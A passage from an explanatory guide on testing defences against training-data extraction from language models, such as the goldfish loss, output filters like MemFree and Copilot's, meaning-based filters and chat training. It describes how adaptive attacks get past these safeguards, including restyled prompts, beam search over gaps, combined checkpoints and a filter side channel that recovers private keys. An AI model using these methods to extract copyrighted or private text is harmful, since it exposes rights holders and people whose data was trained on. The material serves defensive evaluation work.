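The next step is to run the published attack on the undefended model. This gives the baseline for measuring protection and shows that the attack code works. If the attack extracts nothing here, its failure on the defended model is not evidence that the defence works.

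The undefended model should differ from the defended one only in the defence. Developers often make other changes when they add a defence, such as training longer to recover lost accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the defence and keeping those changes. If the attack still fails, one of those changes is interfering with it.

Rebuilding a defence can take longer than attacking it. Researchers who examined nine image defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them. Asking the developer for code and weights saves time and avoids the risk of testing a faulty copy.

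### Step 3: Write down the assumption

Every defence without a mathematical proof relies on some assumption about what an attacker will do or what a model can learn. The evaluator should state that assumption as a claim that an experiment could disprove. For example, an evaluator can test the claim "The model cannot guess the tokens that we left out of training", but "The model is private" is too vague to test.

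Tramèr and colleagues looked for such assumptions by reading each paper and then its source code. Complicated defences often depended on one or two components, and attacking only those was simpler and stronger than attacking everything at once.

| Type of defence | Assumption | Kind of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | The developer found all the copies, and a model does not memorise a text it sees once. | Test texts that have near-duplicates, and combine results from several prompts and model versions. |
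| Leaving tokens out of training | The model cannot guess the missing tokens, and the same ones are missing from every copy. | Search over possible continuations, and test texts with slightly different copies. |
| Differential privacy | The unit that the guarantee covers, such as one document, matches what needs protecting. | Test information that is spread over several documents. |
| Unlearning | The model has lost the text and has not just stopped producing it in the developer's tests. | Change the prompts, train the model further, or examine its internals. |
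| Blocked decoding and output filters | Copying that matters is exact, or close to exact. | Look for outputs that carry the same text in an altered form. |
| Refusal and chat training | The model behaves as trained in every context. | Test contexts that the training did not cover. |

### Step 4: Find where the assumption fails

The evaluator can change the decoding, the measure of success or the inputs, including the choice of training texts. Aerni and colleagues argue that a reliable evaluation adapts both the attack and the test records to the defence.

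Where the prompt starts in a text also matters. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on book passages of about 8,000 tokens. Given the first 50 tokens, the largest model reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the 500 passages it had seen 128 times. Recall fell sharply when the prompt started further into the passage. Smaller models did worse with long prompts than with short ones when both started at the beginning of the passage, but longer prompts helped when they started later. An evaluator who tests only one prompt length and one starting point could therefore miss most of what a model has memorised.

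Even the text that originally preceded a passage is not always the best prompt for extracting it. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of extracting personal details from models at different stages of training. Prompting with the original preceding text usually extracted far fewer details than the best method. In one category, the best method extracted over ten times as many.

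An attacker can change the decoding, for example by drawing many samples or searching systematically for likely continuations. Some measures of success count only exact copies, while others also accept near-verbatim ones, and the choice of measure can change the result as much as the attack does.

An automated search also needs to be guided by a score that tracks success. Tramèr and colleagues found evaluations in which even a perfect search would have failed, because the highest-scoring result was not a successful attack. The same problem can arise in extraction. An attacker might search for the most probable continuation because memorised text is probable, but a sentence repeated over and over is also very probable, so a longer search could find more repetition and less training text.

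### Step 5: Search, look at the failures and revise

The first attack should be simple, because it is easier to see why a simple attack is not working. Tramèr and colleagues added complexity only when a simpler attack had failed, and all of their successful attacks were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original evaluations.

It is usually most useful to check where each output first departs from the training text. If they always depart at the same kind of token, the defence is probably acting there, and the attacker can try alternatives at that point. If the output turns into a refusal, the text may still be in the weights. If it turns into repetition, the decoding rule may be the cause. Each explanation suggests a different next attempt, and the evaluator should test the explanation before building a more elaborate attack on it.

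If an evaluator tries fifty attacks on one set of texts and picks the best, that attack's score will partly reflect luck. It is better to develop the attack on one set of training texts and report its results on another, with matched controls that receive the same number of attempts. The evaluator should also keep a record of the attacks that failed. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that one reason developers adapt attacks poorly is that papers usually describe only the final, successful attack.

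### Step 6: Run sanity checks

Some results are impossible if an attack is working properly. Carlini and colleagues list many checks of this kind for image classifiers, and most have a close equivalent in extraction:

- **More budget never lowers the best result.** An attacker with 1,000 samples can always ignore 900 of them. If a larger search finds fewer texts, its score is probably leading it astray, and the evaluator should count a text as extracted if any of the searches found it.
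- **More access never hurts.** Someone with the weights can do everything that a chat user can do. If the chat attack recovers a text that the weights attack misses, the weights attack needs work. This comparison has to be made text by text, because two attacks can have the same average and succeed on different texts.
- **The attack works with the defence off.** It should also get stronger as the evaluator weakens the defence, for example by leaving fewer tokens out of training.
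- **A new attack works on something known to be weak.** If nobody has used the attack before, the evaluator can build a deliberately leaky model and check that the attack succeeds there.
- **Randomness is not hiding a bug.** If a defence makes random choices, the evaluator can fix them. An attack that still fails probably has some other problem.
- **The attack does not "extract" text the model never saw.** The evaluator should run it on matched controls to check.

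An evaluation can pass all of these checks and still be unsound. The 2019 guide warns that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy its whole checklist, and that some of the strongest defences known at the time would fail at least one item.

### The goldfish loss as a worked example

The goldfish loss is a good defence to practise on because it is simple and its developers tested it unusually well. It leaves about one token in k out of the training objective. Those tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so it has to guess them when reproducing the passage later.

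The main tests in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* used a fixed attack, which prompted the model with the true opening of a training document and decoded greedily. In one test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 times each. It reproduced 84 of them word for word after ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4. They also tested a smaller model that had seen 2,000 documents 50 times each. At k = 4, in 81% of cases its first error fell on a token that had been left out of the loss, so the defence does seem to work as intended.

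**The assumption about guessing.** Suppose a passage has n tokens and u of them had no training signal. If the model guesses each missing token correctly with probability g, and gets each of the others right with probability p, then:

P(exact match) = g^u × p^(n − u)

With k = 4, about 12 tokens in a 50-token passage would be missing. If g is 0.7, errors are independent and the model always gets the other tokens right, the chance of an exact match is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. But the model gets an average of 46.4 tokens right, or about 93%, and about 88% of passages would have five or fewer wrong tokens. The defence would therefore appear to give almost complete protection in a test that requires an exact match, but very little in one that allows 10% of the tokens to differ.

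In practice the model does not usually return to the original text after a wrong guess. The calculation assumes that it does, which would give overlap scores of around 0.93. When the researchers measured overlap in the smaller model at k = 3 and k = 4, most scores were in the same range as those of a model that had never seen the documents. One wrong token seems to be enough to make the rest of the output diverge from the original. Accepting near-verbatim matches is therefore unlikely to defeat the goldfish loss on its own, and the attacker still has to find the right token at each gap.

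The attacker can fill the gaps by searching over the model's most probable tokens. Suppose the right token is among the model's top three choices at 95% of the gaps. With 12 gaps per passage, the exact text would be among about 531,000 combinations (3¹²) for 54% of passages (0.95¹²). The attacker does not need to try them all. A correct guess leads back to text that the model has learned, so the following tokens should become very probable, and the search can drop guesses where this doesn't happen.

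The developers tried an attack like this on the model trained 50 times on each document. They used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial continuations, here 30, extends each of them and retains the most probable. The defence held at k = 3, but beam search increasingly outperformed greedy decoding at higher values of k, where fewer tokens are left out of the training loss. A claim about the goldfish loss therefore needs to state the value of k. The attacker had the true beginning of each text and control over decoding. The developers consider this a very strong threat model, but anyone who downloads an open model can control its decoding. A sensible next check would be whether the defence still holds at k = 3 with 60 continuations.

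The protection is weaker for short secrets than for long ones. In the developers' example, k = 3 and the model correctly predicts 99.9% of trained tokens and 95% of missing ones. The chance of reproducing 256 tokens falls from 77% to about 1%, but for 16 tokens it falls only from 98% to 75%. A password's missing tokens would be much harder to guess than those in this example, but at k = 4, about 10% of eight-token strings would have no missing tokens (0.75⁸).

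**The assumption about copies.** If a document appears many times and different tokens are left out each time, the model will eventually learn all of them. The goldfish loss tries to prevent this by hashing the tokens just before each position. The hash turns them into an effectively random number, which determines whether the next token is left out. Identical passages therefore always have the same gaps, even in different documents.

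Near-duplicates break this because a small difference in the preceding tokens changes the hash, so a token missing from one copy may be present in another. With k = 4, two copies with unrelated gaps would leave only about 3 of 50 tokens missing from both. In the earlier example, the chance of an exact match would rise from 1.4% to about 34%.

*Apertus* reports this failure in practice. Its developers tested 10,672 book passages, and 22 had an overlap score of 0.7 or more, all from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which also appear in many versions on the web. Those versions often break lines in different places, and the books had a line break about every 21.5 tokens. Apertus used the previous 50 tokens for the hash, so every position had at least one line break in its window. The original method used 13 tokens, which would have left up to about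 40% of positions unaffected. With a very short window, however, the model may never learn common phrases. The original developers recommend standardising the text before hashing, which should deal with differences in formatting but not in wording.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports a more extreme experiment. The researchers took texts of about 1,000 characters that the models were very unlikely to have seen, made up to 2,000 copies of each, and replaced different tokens with random ones in every copy. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with 500 million parameters could complete a text word for word when half the tokens in each copy were random. The researchers describe this as a counter-case to the goldfish loss. Real training data rarely contains hundreds of copies with such different gaps, so the experiment shows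 that a model can piece a text together from such copies but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

Most later evaluations of the goldfish loss have used fixed attacks. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied it to models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, leaving out half of the tokens. Exact matches fell to about the rate for text that was not used in the additional training. For the largest model, they rose slightly as training continued, probably because it had memorised some of the missing tokens when it first trained on Wikipedia. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) tested the original developers' models and confirmed that leaving out more tokens reduces memorisation but makes the model worse at predicting text.

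The *Apertus* developers revised their attack after looking at its failures. Under greedy decoding, their model often repeated itself, which could have produced low overlap scores even if it had memorised the books. They switched to random sampling, which gave text about as varied as the originals. The scores stayed as low as those for unfamiliar books, which rules out repetition as the explanation. However, they reported average scores, which could hide a rare success among many attempts. The passages that leaked most also changed with where the prompt started, so an attacker should try several starting points.

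*Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger attack on a harder target. The researchers placed 100 invented private values, such as account numbers and recovery codes, in the training data of two models. The attacker had about the first three-quarters of each value and could sample 128 continuations, and one close match counted as a recovery. Without a defence, the attacker recovered 66% of the values from a fine-tuned 20-billion-parameter model and 97% from a small model trained from scratch. The goldfish loss reduced extraction but made the models substantially less useful. Short values that appear in many different contexts are probably close to the worst case for it, because it can leave out different tokens in each context. The paper proposes a rival method, which leaves out the tokens that another model predicts poorly. At its strongest setting, this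 method reduced extraction to about 2% for both models.

The goldfish loss also gives much less protection against membership inference. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack based on the model's prediction error had a true-positive rate above 95% without the defence and below 10% at k = 3 or 4. When the developers changed the attack to account for how compressible each text was, the true-positive rate stayed well above 60% at every setting they tried. The model learns from most of the tokens in a document, so it is not surprising that an attacker can tell the document was in the training data.

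The evidence suggests that the goldfish loss with a low k greatly reduces word-for-word copying of long texts that appear in identical form. It is weaker for famous texts with many versions, and probably for short secrets. No independent team appears to have published a large search over the gaps at k = 3, which is the attack most likely to change this conclusion.

### Combining prompts, model sizes and checkpoints

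An attacker can also become stronger by running ordinary attacks many times and keeping everything they extract. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) measured how much this adds. The study used Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, all trained on the same public data in the same order. Pythia's developers also released checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training.

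The researchers sampled 100,000 training passages and ran the standard test with different prompt lengths, checkpoints, and model sizes (five, from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters). They counted a passage as extracted if at least one combination of prompt and model reproduced it exactly.

Longer prompts, larger models and later checkpoints each extracted more text on average. But some passages came out only with a shorter prompt, a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint, so the combined total was higher than the best single result. Varying the prompt alone extracted over 20% more text, and combining checkpoints extracted more than 1.5 times as much as any one of them. Varying two factors together gave two to three times the basic rate, and adding the third factor gave a smaller further increase. The reported overall gain is up to twofold.

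Deleting or masking random tokens in the prompt greatly reduced extraction. Adding random characters before the prompt reduced it less and brought out a few new passages. Even this small effect could matter against a defence that acts on particular prompts.

Combining attack setups also recovered more personal information. The researchers took 2,000 names, addresses and similar details, prompted models with the text that preceded each one, and checked whether it appeared in the next 100 tokens. The best single setup recovered 22% of the details. Combining model sizes raised this to 31%, and combining checkpoints raised it to 33%. Some of these matches may have been lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts.

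**Deduplication under the stronger attack.** More and colleagues repeated the tests on versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated data. Deduplication lowered the extraction rate, but combining attacks raised it again substantially. Under the same combined attack, the deduplicated models still leaked less than the ordinary ones. The combined attack recovered about as much from the deduplicated models as the best single attack did from the ordinary ones, so an evaluator who compared those two figures would wrongly conclude that deduplication has no effect. The deduplicated models also went through their smaller dataset about one and a half times, so they saw many passages twice, which may have reduced the benefit.

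Near-duplicates also limit how well deduplication works as a defence. *Mosaic Memory* (2024) planted slightly different copies of a text in training data and found that changing four tokens in each copy lowered the AUC of a membership inference attack only from 0.90 to 0.87. The Pile, the dataset used to train the original Pythia models, contains many such copies, and ordinary deduplication tools tend to miss them.

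In another experiment, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* removed 50-token passages that a model had memorised from the training data and then trained a new model from scratch. When only exact copies were removed, the new model could still complete up to 40% of the passages. Also removing any text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages reduced this to about 1%, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals, but it deleted about 31% of the training data.

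The researchers took the 40% as a sign that models can complete text they never trained on. Cooper and colleagues disagree. They argue that a near-duplicate is effectively a copy, so the model was reproducing memorised text. This seems right for the passages the researchers traced, since they found near-duplicates of every one. Either way, a developer who deletes only exact copies has not removed the text.

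An attacker needs no special access to vary the prompt. According to More and colleagues, a $5 subscription in September 2024 allowed 500 requests a minute to GPT-4 and 3,500 to GPT-3.5, or roughly 720,000 and 5 million a day. Any evaluation of a public service should therefore allow repeated prompting, unless the provider enforces a much lower limit.

An attacker can realistically get access to several sizes of a model if the model family is open or if a company sells small and large versions. Whether this helps depends on how much training data the versions share. Pythia is close to the best case for an attacker because its models all share the same training data.

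Checkpoints are the least realistic of the three, because few developers outside open research projects publish copies saved during training. Commercial providers do update their models, and users can sometimes choose between versions, but a new release may involve different data and new safety training as well as more training steps, so the gain of 1.5 times may not apply to it. However, in the published version of the study, the combined attack also did better than existing attacks in a test on closed-source models.

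Checking the results also takes effort. More and colleagues had the training data, so they could immediately tell whether an output was correct. A real attacker with twenty different answers to the same prompt may not know which one is genuine. A newspaper looking for its own articles can compare the outputs with its archive, but for someone collecting phone numbers, checking could be the main obstacle. An evaluator should decide in advance whether the attacker has some way to check, and count only the outputs that attacker could recognise as genuine.

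### When to stop

No test can show that an attack is the best possible, so the evaluator needs a practical rule for when to stop. In their guide, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the effort and checking whether the result improves. If 2,000 samples per passage extract no more than 1,000 did, taking more samples probably won't help. A different kind of attack might still extract more, but running several near-identical ones adds little.

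The evaluator can reasonably stop when doubling the effort no longer improves the results, the sanity checks pass, and they have tried at least one attack designed for each weakness they could identify in the defence's assumption. They can also stop when they run out of money, if the attacker in the threat model would have run out too. Otherwise, they should report that the budget ran out before the results levelled off.

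Failing to extract a text is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, even against the same attack. If 128 samples all fail to reproduce a text, the chance of success per sample could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who took 1,000 samples would almost certainly get the text. There is no such calculation for attacks the evaluator did not try. As Cooper and colleagues put it, a negative result under one procedure "says nothing about calibrated claims under another".

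An adaptive attack can also fail because the person who designed it lacked skill or motivation. Most of the developers of the thirteen image defences had tried and failed to break their own work, but another team then succeeded with familiar tools. Developers know their defence better than anyone, but they have good reason to hope that it holds. An evaluation is more convincing when people with no stake in the result have had the code, the weights and enough time to attack the defence. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper tried to re-evaluate existing defences against adversarial images for every ten that proposed one.

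## Output filters that block copied text

Output filters leave the model unchanged and try to stop copied text from reaching the user. A developer can add one to a finished model and extend it when a rights holder complains, which is much cheaper than retraining. But a filter blocks only text that matches its rule, so an attacker can defeat it by getting the same text in a slightly different form, even if the rule works as intended.

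### Checking the whole output or each token

The simpler design checks the model's finished output against the training set and withholds any match. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, call this "retroactive censoring" and point out two problems. If the model assigns very high probability to a memorised passage, it will probably produce it again on every retry, so the user may get no answer. If the filter compares the output as a whole, a model can copy several sentences, diverge from the original and still pass.

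Their alternative, MemFree, checks each token before it becomes part of the output:

1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. The software joins the proposed token to the nine tokens before it and looks up this ten-token sequence, or 10-gram, in a list made from the training data.
3. If the 10-gram is on the list, the software sets that token's probability to zero, and the decoding rule chooses from the remaining tokens.
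4. Once a token passes, the software adds it to the text and moves on to the next one.

The software only needs to check the 10-gram that ends in the new token, because it has already checked the earlier ones. The model never has to start again, and the method works with greedy decoding or random sampling.

The list has to be small enough to search at every step, although the training set may be huge. MemFree therefore stores it in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a 10-gram, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To look up a 10-gram, it computes the positions the same way and checks those bits. If any bit is still zero, the 10-gram is definitely not on the list. If all of them are one, it is probably on the list, but it may be a false alarm because other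 entries can set the same bits.

The size depends on the number of entries N and the false-alarm rate f:

bits needed = −N × ln(f) / (ln 2)²

Ippolito and colleagues accepted a false-alarm rate of about 1%, which requires about 9.6 bits per 10-gram. For the Pile, a dataset of about 800 GB of text, the filter took up 1.6 GB when they included only 10-grams that appeared at least ten times. Including every 10-gram would have taken 40.5 GB. On one processor core, 10,000 lookups took about 50 milliseconds.

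### What MemFree lets through

MemFree almost completely achieves its aim of preventing word-for-word copying. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model reproduced more than 12,000 training passages word for word without MemFree, but only four with it. All four appeared fewer than ten times in the Pile, so they were not in the filter.

Ippolito and colleagues then used BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of one to four words, to measure how similar the outputs were to the original text. A perfect match scores 1. Larger models normally produce closer copies, but with MemFree the average score stayed at about 0.6 for every size of GPT-Neo. The filter reduced similarity substantially, especially for passages that appeared many times in the data, but had little effect on outputs that were not already close copies. Some filtered outputs were still recognisable as the original passage.

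This happens because changing one token is enough to break up a match. When the filter blocks a token, greedy decoding takes the next most probable one, which may be a synonym, a misspelling or an ampersand in place of "and". The model can then copy the next nine tokens before the filter intervenes again. It can therefore reproduce a 50-token passage with five changes, a difference of 10%, which Google's tests of Gemini would still count as an approximate match. In 0.16% of cases, MemFree made the output noticeably more similar to the original.

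Under the goldfish loss, by contrast, one wrong token usually made the rest of the output diverge from the original text. This is probably because a model behind MemFree has learned every token of the passage and can easily return to it, whereas a model trained with the goldfish loss soon reaches another token it wasn't trained to predict.

When the filter blocked the model's first choices, the model's second choices got past it without anyone having to design an attack. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) also found that MemFree reduced copying but did not eliminate it.

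### GitHub Copilot and changes of style

According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company added an option to its programming assistant, Copilot, that June to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code. Ippolito and colleagues tested this filter by giving Copilot the opening of a famous function from the video game *Quake*, and the filter stopped it from completing the code. When they changed the style of the opening, such as its naming conventions, the model continued in the new style but otherwise reproduced the function, and the filter did not block it.

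This adaptive attack exploited the assumption that copied text looks the same as the original. It worked because the model could recall the code and restyle it at the same time, so more capable models may make this weakness worse.

Copilot's output also got past the filter when the researchers used unaltered training text as the prompt. Some suggestions were nearly exact copies with small errors or different capitalization or spacing. Spacing should not have mattered, because GitHub said the filter ignored it. The researchers suspect the model had replaced tabs with spaces. They give individual examples rather than a failure rate, so it is unclear how often this happened.

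They also tested two versions of GPT-3 and two sizes of Google's PaLM to see whether a similar filter would have the same problem with these models. The prompts were 100-word extracts from well-known texts, either unchanged, with doubled spaces, or entirely in lower or upper case. The researchers counted a continuation as memorised if its BLEU score was at least 0.75. The newer GPT-3 version continued 30 of 42 open-source licences from the unchanged text, 25 from lower-case text and 13 from upper-case text. The older version continued 20 of 100 famous speeches from the unchanged text and 14 from lower-case text.

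A developer can handle these changes by standardising case and spacing before looking for matches. Renamed variables, translations and reworded sentences are much harder to anticipate.

### What a blocked output reveals

A filter can also leak information that is not in the model. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that if a filter blocks every sequence in the training data, any sequence that gets through cannot be in that data. Showing that a text is in the data is harder, because when it does not appear, either the filter blocked it or the model was unlikely to produce it. The researchers therefore created conditions in which an unfiltered model would almost certainly produce the text, so its absence suggested that the filter had blocked it.

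They first used this method to estimate when Copilot's training data was collected. They tested code that programmers had added to a popular open-source project on different dates. The filter appeared to block some of the older code but nothing from after October 2021, which was also the cutoff for other OpenAI models at the time.

A second experiment used a filter containing 1,000 private keys on GPT-Neo models. These keys are long random strings that work like passwords for logging in to other computers. The models had never seen the keys, so they could not have memorised them. Starting from only the header that all such keys share, the attack recovered about 90% of them, using around 340,000 queries per key. At 500 requests a minute, the limit that More and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2024, that would take about 11 hours per key.

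No change to training, including differential privacy, would have prevented this, because the information came from the filter. Differential privacy limits only what the model learns from each record.

The attack depends on what the filter contains. Debenedetti and colleagues assumed that it listed every 20-token sequence in the training data, including those that appeared only once. The 1.6 GB version of MemFree would not have listed a key that appeared once, so its refusals would not have revealed the key, but it also would not have stopped a model that had memorised the key from printing it. A developer who wants a filter to protect rare private text has to put that text in the filter, and its refusals can then reveal that text. Filters are better suited to protecting copyright than privacy, since an attacker learns little by confirming a sentence from a published work such as a bestselling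 novel.

### Filters in current products

Copilot still has a filter, which GitHub describes as comparing each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with an index of public repositories on GitHub. Depending on the user's settings, Copilot either discards a match or shows it with a link to the source. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and it may lack very recent code because GitHub updates it only every few months. The adaptive tests described above date from 2022 and 2023, and no one appears to have published a retest of the current version.

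Google also stops some of its models' outputs during generation. Google Cloud's developer documentation page *vertexai.preview.generative models.FinishReason* lists "RECITATION" as one reason for stopping, used when the system flagged the response for "unauthorized citations". This filter also appears to have no published adaptive tests.

### Rewriting the output

BloomScrub, introduced in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), checks finished outputs and tries to repair them. It standardises case, spacing and punctuation, then uses a Bloom filter of 25-character sequences to find quotations from protected texts. If a quotation is too long, a second model rewrites the response and the check is repeated. If the quotation remains after a set number of attempts, the system can decline to answer.

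The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles, gave it the first 200 tokens of each article and compared its output with the next 200. The table shows the longest run of characters the model copied from any article in each of two datasets.

| Defence | NewsSpan | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 542 | 314 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |
| BloomScrub, with the option to decline | 41 | 42 |

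MemFree also damaged some sentences. In one example it produced "is forecast to approach" with an extra space, apparently because it had blocked the end of "forecasted". BloomScrub avoids this by rewriting the whole response, and its outputs differed more from the originals.

When it can decline to answer, BloomScrub guarantees that no exact quotation above the chosen length gets through if the source is on its list. The guarantee does not cover paraphrases or translations. Zhang and colleagues used fixed prompts and greedy decoding, so they did not test requests for the text in an altered form. They also did not test whether refusals reveal what is on the list, which seems likely if users can see when the system declines.

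### Filtering by meaning

Some newer defences try to recognise protected content even when it is reworded. *SCOPE* (2025) notes that paraphrases and minor edits may bypass MemFree, and instead uses the model's internal representation of meaning.

Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*, tested a defence of this kind on a Llama model that they had made to memorise five public-domain novels. Before the model answers, a classifier examines its internal activity, and the system returns a fixed refusal if the request seems to call for protected text. The share of each passage that the model copied in long runs fell from 26% to 3%. The classifier also blocked 84% of requests to describe events in the books, as intended, but mistakenly blocked 16% of simple factual questions.

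The same study tested contrastive decoding, which uses a small model trained on the protected books. At each step, the software subtracts the small model's scores from the main model's, making the books' wording less likely. This reduced copying only from 26% to about 20%, and subtracting more made little difference because a rule that keeps the text fluent excludes any token less than a tenth as probable as the main model's first choice. When the first choice has a probability above about 91%, as with the most strongly memorised tokens, the rule excludes every other token, so contrastive decoding cannot change the output.

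Alshehyari and colleagues used questions that an ordinary user might ask and left deliberate extraction attacks to future work. Neither result shows how these defences would perform against an attacker who knew about them.

Reducing exact copying can increase paraphrasing. In a test reported in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), adjusting a Pythia model's internal activity reduced exact copies from 54% to 25% of outputs, while outputs that were close in meaning but not exact rose from 31% to 36%. The two categories together fell from 84% to 60%, a proportional reduction about half as large as that for exact copies alone.

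### Staying close to a safe model

Another approach compares the model with a "safe" one trained without the protected texts, and needs no list of those texts. It assumes that a safe model would be very unlikely to produce a long protected passage by chance. Near access-freeness, the formal version of this idea, requires the protected system's output probabilities to stay within a set distance of the safe model's.

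One defence against copied text uses two models trained on different data. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) describes a method called CP-Δ, which takes the lower of the two models' probabilities for each output and rescales the results. A passage that only one model has memorised then becomes unlikely. Near-duplicates would presumably weaken this protection, because both models could memorise a text that appears in both datasets.

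*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines a powerful model with a smaller one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the method blends the two models' predictions, staying as close to the powerful model as a budget allows. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, and the budget starts smaller if the prompt looks memorised. On excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the powerful model and the smaller one.

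The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, but Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, shows that it can be empty. Suppose the safe model gives a passage the probability e^(−S), where S measures how surprising the passage is to that model. In the simplest version of the guarantee, a total budget of K means:

probability of the passage ≤ e^K × e^(−S) = e^(K − S)

If K is at least as large as S, the limit is 1 or more and rules nothing out. Anchored decoding uses an average measure of distance, but its guarantee also rules nothing out once K reaches S. Its developers used a budget of 3 units per token, or 600 for a 200-token response. A typical 50-token protected passage has an S of about 160. The budget exceeded S for all 758 protected passages that Vijayavallabh tested.

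The model may not copy even when the guarantee is empty. In tests on nine pairs of models, copying began only when the budget per token reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the passage's average surprise per token. These tests varied the budget and the models but used the openings of known passages as prompts, so they were closer to a fixed attack run at many settings than to an adaptive one. At a budget of 0.5 units per token, the guarantee still allows up to a 63% chance of copying a typical 50-token passage. Automated judges found the output at that setting no better than the safe model's.

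Vijayavallabh proposes generating several responses with the safe model alone and choosing the best. With 64 responses, text of any length can become at most 64 times as likely as it was under the safe model. The test was adaptive in one respect, because it let an attacker choose the response rated most probable by a model that had memorised the text. The attacker extracted none of the 100 protected passages, even with 256 responses to choose from. However, the output can't be better than what the safe model can produce. On a server that runs only the safe model, generating 64 responses also takes about 22 times as much computation as anchored decoding. If the safe model has memorised protected text, choosing among its responses can increase the leakage, by up to seven times in these tests.

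*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition of near access-freeness and still enable word-for-word copying. It also notes that the definition guarantees nothing across many prompts. Vijayavallabh cites work by Segal and colleagues that extracted text from models with this kind of protection.

### Looser matching and innocent text

A filter can catch more altered copies if it looks for shorter matches or similar meanings, but it will also block more innocent text. MemFree's ten-token threshold is about 40 characters of English, so it intervenes much sooner than Copilot's 150-character filter. Some names are longer than 40 characters, such as Zhang and colleagues' example, "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which has 62 characters and no obvious paraphrase.

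Ippolito and colleagues checked how often the correct answers in standard language tests contained a 10-gram that MemFree would block. For summaries of US legislation, 89% of the answers contained at least one, often the name of a law. Only 3% of the individual 10-grams were affected, and the filter's false alarms account for about one percentage point of that. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a text with 200 lookups has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing in it matches. Reducing false alarms tenfold would require a filter only 50% larger.

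Results were worse in other languages. In one Russian test, MemFree would have blocked 43% of the 10-grams. GPT-Neo's tokenizer was designed for English and splits Russian words into many pieces, so ten tokens may cover only a few common words. A developer who sets a threshold in tokens should check it separately for each language.

A shorter list also reduces the problem. When Vijayavallabh gave MemFree a list of specific protected works, it did not intervene on any of 850 ordinary prompts and reduced near-verbatim copying of those works from 42% to 2%. It did not protect works not on the list.

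Matching by meaning makes the trade-off harder. Alshehyari and colleagues set a similarity threshold that unrelated books would rarely exceed. It flagged 5% of the undefended model's answers about events in the novels. In a sample of 50 answers, at least two of three reviewers agreed that 48% posed a possible copyright risk. A filter with that threshold would therefore miss most of what these reviewers objected to, while a lower threshold would block more ordinary discussion of the books.

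Broad blocking could also stop innocent questions. The classifier in the same study blocked 87% of attempts to continue the novels' text, but also 16% of innocent factual questions. If one in a hundred requests about a book were an attempt to copy it, the classifier would block about 18 innocent questions for every attempt it stopped.

A filter may also recognise a text correctly and still be wrong to block it. Halas, a developer using Google's Gemini models, reported in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API* that the system refused to translate text from Halas's own website. The filter had correctly identified the source but could not check who owned it. Copilot's option to show the source instead of blocking the code avoids this problem, since programmers can check the licence and decide for themselves. This option would not work for private information, because showing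 the text is itself harmful.

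## Models trained to refuse or to stay in a chat style

Output filters work outside the model, but most commercial chatbots also have a defence inside it. After the model has learned to predict text, the developer trains it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. Researchers call this stage alignment or chat training. OpenAI has listed preventing accidental copying among its aims, but much of the protection is a side effect of training the model to act as an assistant. When a user pastes the opening of a newspaper article into a chatbot, it will probably summarise the article or ask what the user wants rather than continue the text.

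Chatbots therefore tend to do very well on the standard test of discoverable extraction, but researchers have recovered large amounts of training text from several of them, including nearly all of a Harry Potter novel.

### Why the standard test fails on chatbots

The standard test works only if the model continues its prompt like an unfinished document. A chat service places the user's words inside a template that marks them as a message needing a reply, so the model never receives bare text to continue. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, identify this template as one of two obstacles to extraction. The other is chat training, which rewards answers that people rate highly, whereas the original training rewarded accurate prediction of the next token.

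A model can refuse or stay in a chat style and still have its training data memorised. A model that gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99 produces the whole passage about 60% of the time. Suppose chat training teaches it to start its replies differently, which lowers the probability of the passage's first token to one in 10,000 and changes nothing else. The chance of getting the passage falls to about 0.006%, and greedy decoding will never produce it. But anyone who can get the model past the first token still has a 61% chance of getting the other 49. Real chat training changes far more than one token's probability, but it can lower the extraction rate in the same way, by making the model less likely to start reciting.

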